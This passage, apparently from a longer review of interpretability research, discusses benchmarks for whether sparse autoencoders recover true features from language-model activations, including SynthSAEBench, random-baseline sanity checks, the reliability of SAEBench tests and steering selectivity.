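- **Unequal frequency.** A few factors are active often and most are rare, as with words in a language. An average of 34 are active in each sample.
- **Hierarchy.** The data set arranges 10,880 of the factors in 128 trees, each with a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can be active only if its parent is, and no two siblings are active together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.
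- **Correlation.** Weak random correlations make some factors more likely to be active together.

They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 codes, a quarter as many as there are factors, because they expect real SAEs to have fewer codes than the language model has concepts. MCC here averages only over matched pairs, so the 12,288 unmatched factors do not lower it.

Besides MCC and F1, the benchmark reports *uniqueness*, the number of distinct factors that are the closest match for at least one code, divided by the number of codes. This is needed because F1 doesn't penalize duplicate codes. If all 4,096 codes copied the same factor perfectly, their average F1 would be 1, but uniqueness would be 1/4,096.

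#### Results by architecture

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five kinds of SAE, using five training seeds per setting and an average of 15 to 45 active codes per sample. The *standard* SAE penalises the total size of the codes. *BatchTopK* keeps only the largest codes across a batch of samples, and *JumpReLU* learns a separate activity threshold for each code. A *Matryoshka* SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activations from its first 128, 512 or 2,048 codes alone, which favours putting common factors first. *Matching pursuit* selects one code at a time, subtracts its contribution from the activation and uses the remainder to select the next.

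The Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them best but had a poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other on all three measures. Reconstruction quality is therefore a poor indicator of how well the true features are recovered on this benchmark, even though training optimises it.

In a further experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping 16,384 factors. With fewer dimensions, the true directions overlap more. This lowered the explained variance of every SAE except matching pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. The MCC fell even though chance MCC rose from about 0.11 with 1,536 dimensions to 0.28 with 256. Matching pursuit apparently reconstructs so well because its more flexible encoder uses accidental overlaps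 between directions.

No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88, while supervised linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. The two averages cover somewhat different factors, because the probes targeted the 4,096 most frequent ones and each SAE was scored on whichever factors its codes resembled. But the probe results show that a linear readout can detect these factors, so missing information does not explain the gap.

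The linear representation hypothesis holds here by construction, so its failure cannot explain the lost MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training. But an SAE with a quarter as many codes as factors minimises its error partly by mixing factors, as in the example of A and B. So some of the lost MCC may come from the SAE's restricted size and training objective, in which case a better optimiser would not recover it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this incentive to mix factors and treat it as part of the problem to solve.

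### Good reconstruction without recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent factors in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 codes, enough for every factor. On average, 20 factors were active at a time, and they set the SAEs to activate the same number of codes. In one version of the data, all factors were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000.

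They count a factor as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine of at least about 0.8 with it. This is more lenient than one-to-one matching because several factors may share the same nearest direction.

| SAE | Factors recovered, equal frequencies | Factors recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
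| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three unsuccessful SAEs still explained 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations. With unequal frequencies, all four recovered mainly the most common factors. The result for TopK, which keeps the 20 largest codes in every sample, shows that the directions can be learned from such data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

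The chance level matters more here than in SynthSAEBench. The formula gives √(2 log 3,200 / 100) = 0.40, and the exact distribution gives an average best cosine of about 0.37, or 0.35 if the sign must also match, as this study requires. A mean cosine of 0.4 would therefore indicate almost no recovery. The 0.8 threshold is far above chance, so the low percentages do not depend on correcting for it.

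These data also make it hard to tell which factors are active. A simple encoder estimates a factor's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the factor's direction. With 20 active factors in 100 dimensions, overlaps between directions add random interference with a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the typical strength of an active factor is 1. More than 50 of the roughly 3,180 inactive factors would appear to have a strength above 1. Even an SAE with perfect directions could therefore have a low F1 despite an MCC near 1. In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active factors in 768 dimensions, the interference is only about a fifth of a typical strength.

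Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. That may be true if everything else is held fixed, but real activations also have many more dimensions, which reduces interference.

They also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between each true direction and its nearest code:

| SAE | 20 active codes | 100 active codes |
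|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in the original comparison on the same benchmark. The two comparisons used different scores and training settings. The average in this table includes every factor, however rare, while the benchmark's MCC covers only as many factors as there are codes. A claim that a method is best on SynthSAEBench therefore means little without the score, the number of codes and the number active at once.

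#### Random baselines on a real language model

Researchers judge SAEs on real models by indirect tests because they don't know the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues measured how well partly random SAEs do on these tests. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, while keeping either the directions or the encoder fixed at random values. In a third version, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

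The table gives the results for BatchTopK at one layer, with an average of 160 active codes. *Sparse probing* measures how accurately a single code predicts a concept such as sentiment. *Causal editing* tests whether changing some codes can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without also changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
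|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a separate test, a language model wrote a description of each code and then used it to predict when the code would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose directions were kept near their starting points.

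Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests therefore cannot show that an SAE found meaningful directions. The second claim is better supported than the first. Across three sets of activations from two language models, the fully trained SAEs scored significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for sparse probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. But the gaps in sparse probing are small enough that a score of 0.7 alone is weak evidence that the learned directions are meaningful.

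The baseline that comes closest to full training overall is also not fully random, because training can move its directions until their cosine with their starting points falls to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point, whereas the chance level for 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is only about 0.1. The constrained SAE could therefore have learned a substantial part of many true directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions almost certainly cannot align exactly with a given factor, but exact alignment may not be necessary to pass the tests. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.3 with a perpendicular direction, and it lowered the causal editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

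The version with fully fixed directions is a cleaner control. Also training it on synthetic data would show how much the data, the architecture and chance contribute to F1 when the SAE has learned no directions.

### Comparing recovery across data sets

Changing the synthetic data, for example by strengthening the correlation between factors, also changes which solution SAE training favours. The change in MCC when one kind of SAE is trained on several such data sets is therefore not a reliable measure of robustness. In the example of A and B, suppose B accompanies A in only 20% of cases instead of 80%. The best direction for the single code is then v_A + 0.2v_B, and its cosine with v_A is 0.98 instead of 0.78. In both cases, the SAE has the same size and objective, and the values of its code are exactly right.

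Stronger correlation between factors may even move the two versions of MCC in opposite directions. It pulls the learned direction away from A, which lowers the cosine, but it usually raises the MCC of values for a code whose values mix two factors, as shown earlier. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in SynthSAEBench, explained variance rose for most SAEs, F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear pattern.

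Making the strengths of active factors more variable raised MCC but lowered F1 for every SAE tested. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, found that even the choice of coordinates changes recovery. They generated data from 16 directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time, and stretched the coordinates by different amounts, the largest 100 times the smallest. Stretching loses no information because it can be undone exactly. An SAE trained on the original coordinates had an average matched cosine of 0.84. This fell to 0.50 on stretched coordinates and to 0.48 when the stretch factors were inverted, even though they mapped the learned directions back to the original coordinates before scoring. With so few dimensions, random directions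 would also score roughly 0.5, so the two lower values may reflect no recovery.

Stretching a coordinate by a factor of 100 multiplies its weight in the squared error by 10,000. Correlated factors can have a similar but milder effect, because factors that are often active together increase the variance along the directions they share. Comparing an SAE across correlation settings is therefore less safe than comparing two SAEs within one setting, and a comparison across settings should report the chance level and a reference SAE for each.

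### Do the benchmarks for real models track recovery?

A synthetic dictionary can also be used to check the indirect tests themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with five architectures and seven levels of activity. He then built synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark suite for SAEs on real language models:

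- **Sparse probing** trains a linear probe on the few codes most informative about a concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** (TPP) sets to zero the codes that matter most to the probe for one class, and measures how much more this damages that probe than the probes for related classes.
- **Spurious correlation removal** (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always coincide, sets to zero the codes linked to the unwanted concept, and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

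The table gives Spearman's correlation, across the 35 SAEs, between each test and the two measures of true recovery. The tasks involve only the 4,096 most frequent factors, and each probing task concerns one factor.

| Test | Codes used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
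| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing correlates fairly well with MCC but stops distinguishing good SAEs early. With 16 codes, probe accuracy was above 0.99 for nearly every SAE, although their MCC values ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP with ten codes, the usual setting, had no relation to MCC and a strong negative correlation with F1. SCR with 500 codes gave lower scores to better SAEs. Even with the usual ten, it gave an ideal SAE, built from the true directions and strengths, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR.

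He counts a test as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1, because the two measure different aspects of quality. But as more codes become active, MCC tends to stay level or rise gently, while F1 falls for most architectures because of false activations. A test whose score simply rises with the number of active codes would therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1. TPP with 500 codes and sparse probing with 16 both fit this pattern. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active codes would show how much of the correlation reflects recovery.

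Chanin repeated the analysis on three variants of the synthetic data. The correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, which he takes as a sign that SCR is unreliable. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation computed from five points can easily be off by 0.5. The ideal SAE's low score is stronger evidence against SCR.

He also shuffled the directions of an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, as in the third row of the first table. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, and the score on the test based on written descriptions stayed at 0.790, because both tests use only the codes' activity. A score for causal editing fell from 0.697 to 0.290. High scores on the first two tests are therefore no evidence about the directions. This matters for *steering* a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

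### Recovery and steering with labelled sentences

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested steering in real language models, using text with known factors. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each by voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They could make two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating some of the training sentences.

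Their MCC compares the values of the codes with the concept labels, since the true directions are unknown. For each value of each concept, such as "past tense", they find the code that correlates most strongly with it, then average these correlations. The same code can be chosen more than once. Probes trained on the labels scored well above the SAEs until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between pairs of activations, were best or close to best, and their MCC hardly changed with the correlation between the concepts.

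DCI scores were high for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low for completeness, and a probe typically needed about ten codes per concept to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a code might not change its concept but would rarely affect other concepts.

To test this, they set the best code for each concept value to five times its maximum in training. They then used a probe on the model's last layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They define *selectivity* as the effect on the intended value divided by the summed effects on all values of the other concepts. The table gives the average selectivity when the concepts were only weakly correlated in training.

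| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other concept values, so a typical side effect is around 0.4 times the size of the intended one. Steering pushed the intended concept in the right direction, but high disentanglement did not prevent side effects. On Pythia-70M, the SSAE had a good MCC but was no more selective than the standard SAE.

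One possible explanation is that MCC and DCI measure what a code responds to, whereas steering depends on the direction the code adds. In the example of A and B, the code correlates perfectly with A, but increasing it also adds 0.8 times as much of B. The experiment does not establish that this happened. The later layers of the model could also have spread the effect to other concepts, and steering at five times the maximum may have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

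Mueller and colleagues also steered two codes at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore come from each code affecting several concepts by itself, not from interactions between codes. An evaluator can detect this only by measuring concepts other than the intended one.

### How far synthetic dictionaries resemble language models

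The argument for synthetic dictionaries is that no other setting provides the true directions and strengths. An evaluator who knows these can find that an SAE reconstructs the data well without recovering any of them, or that a popular test penalises a perfect SAE. Researchers can also change one property of the data at a time, and training one SAE on SynthSAEBench takes only 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end processor.

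Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true is unlikely to work on a real model. They add that the benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in language models, including the advantage of supervised probes and the fact that Matryoshka SAEs perform well despite poor reconstruction.

The lower-bound argument holds only if the synthetic data are at least as easy as real activations in every other respect. Directions in SynthSAEBench overlap more than its designers would expect in a modern large model, even one with trillions of factors, and those in the data of Korznikov and colleagues interfere even more. An SAE could fail on such data and do better in a larger model. Nobody knows how many factors a real model has, how often they are active or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody can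 set the difficulty correctly.

Success on synthetic data also doesn't reliably carry over to real activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when factors were equally common, but on real activations, partly random versions of it remained competitive with the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues therefore regard its success as an artefact of the simplified data.

The most basic objection is that real activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite evidence that some concepts lie on curved surfaces or other shapes that no single direction captures. A circular concept such as the day of the week would need at least two directions, and an SAE might split the circle among many codes, as with the intervals discussed earlier. A benchmark in which every factor is a single direction cannot show whether such a split represents the concept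 well or fails to find it.
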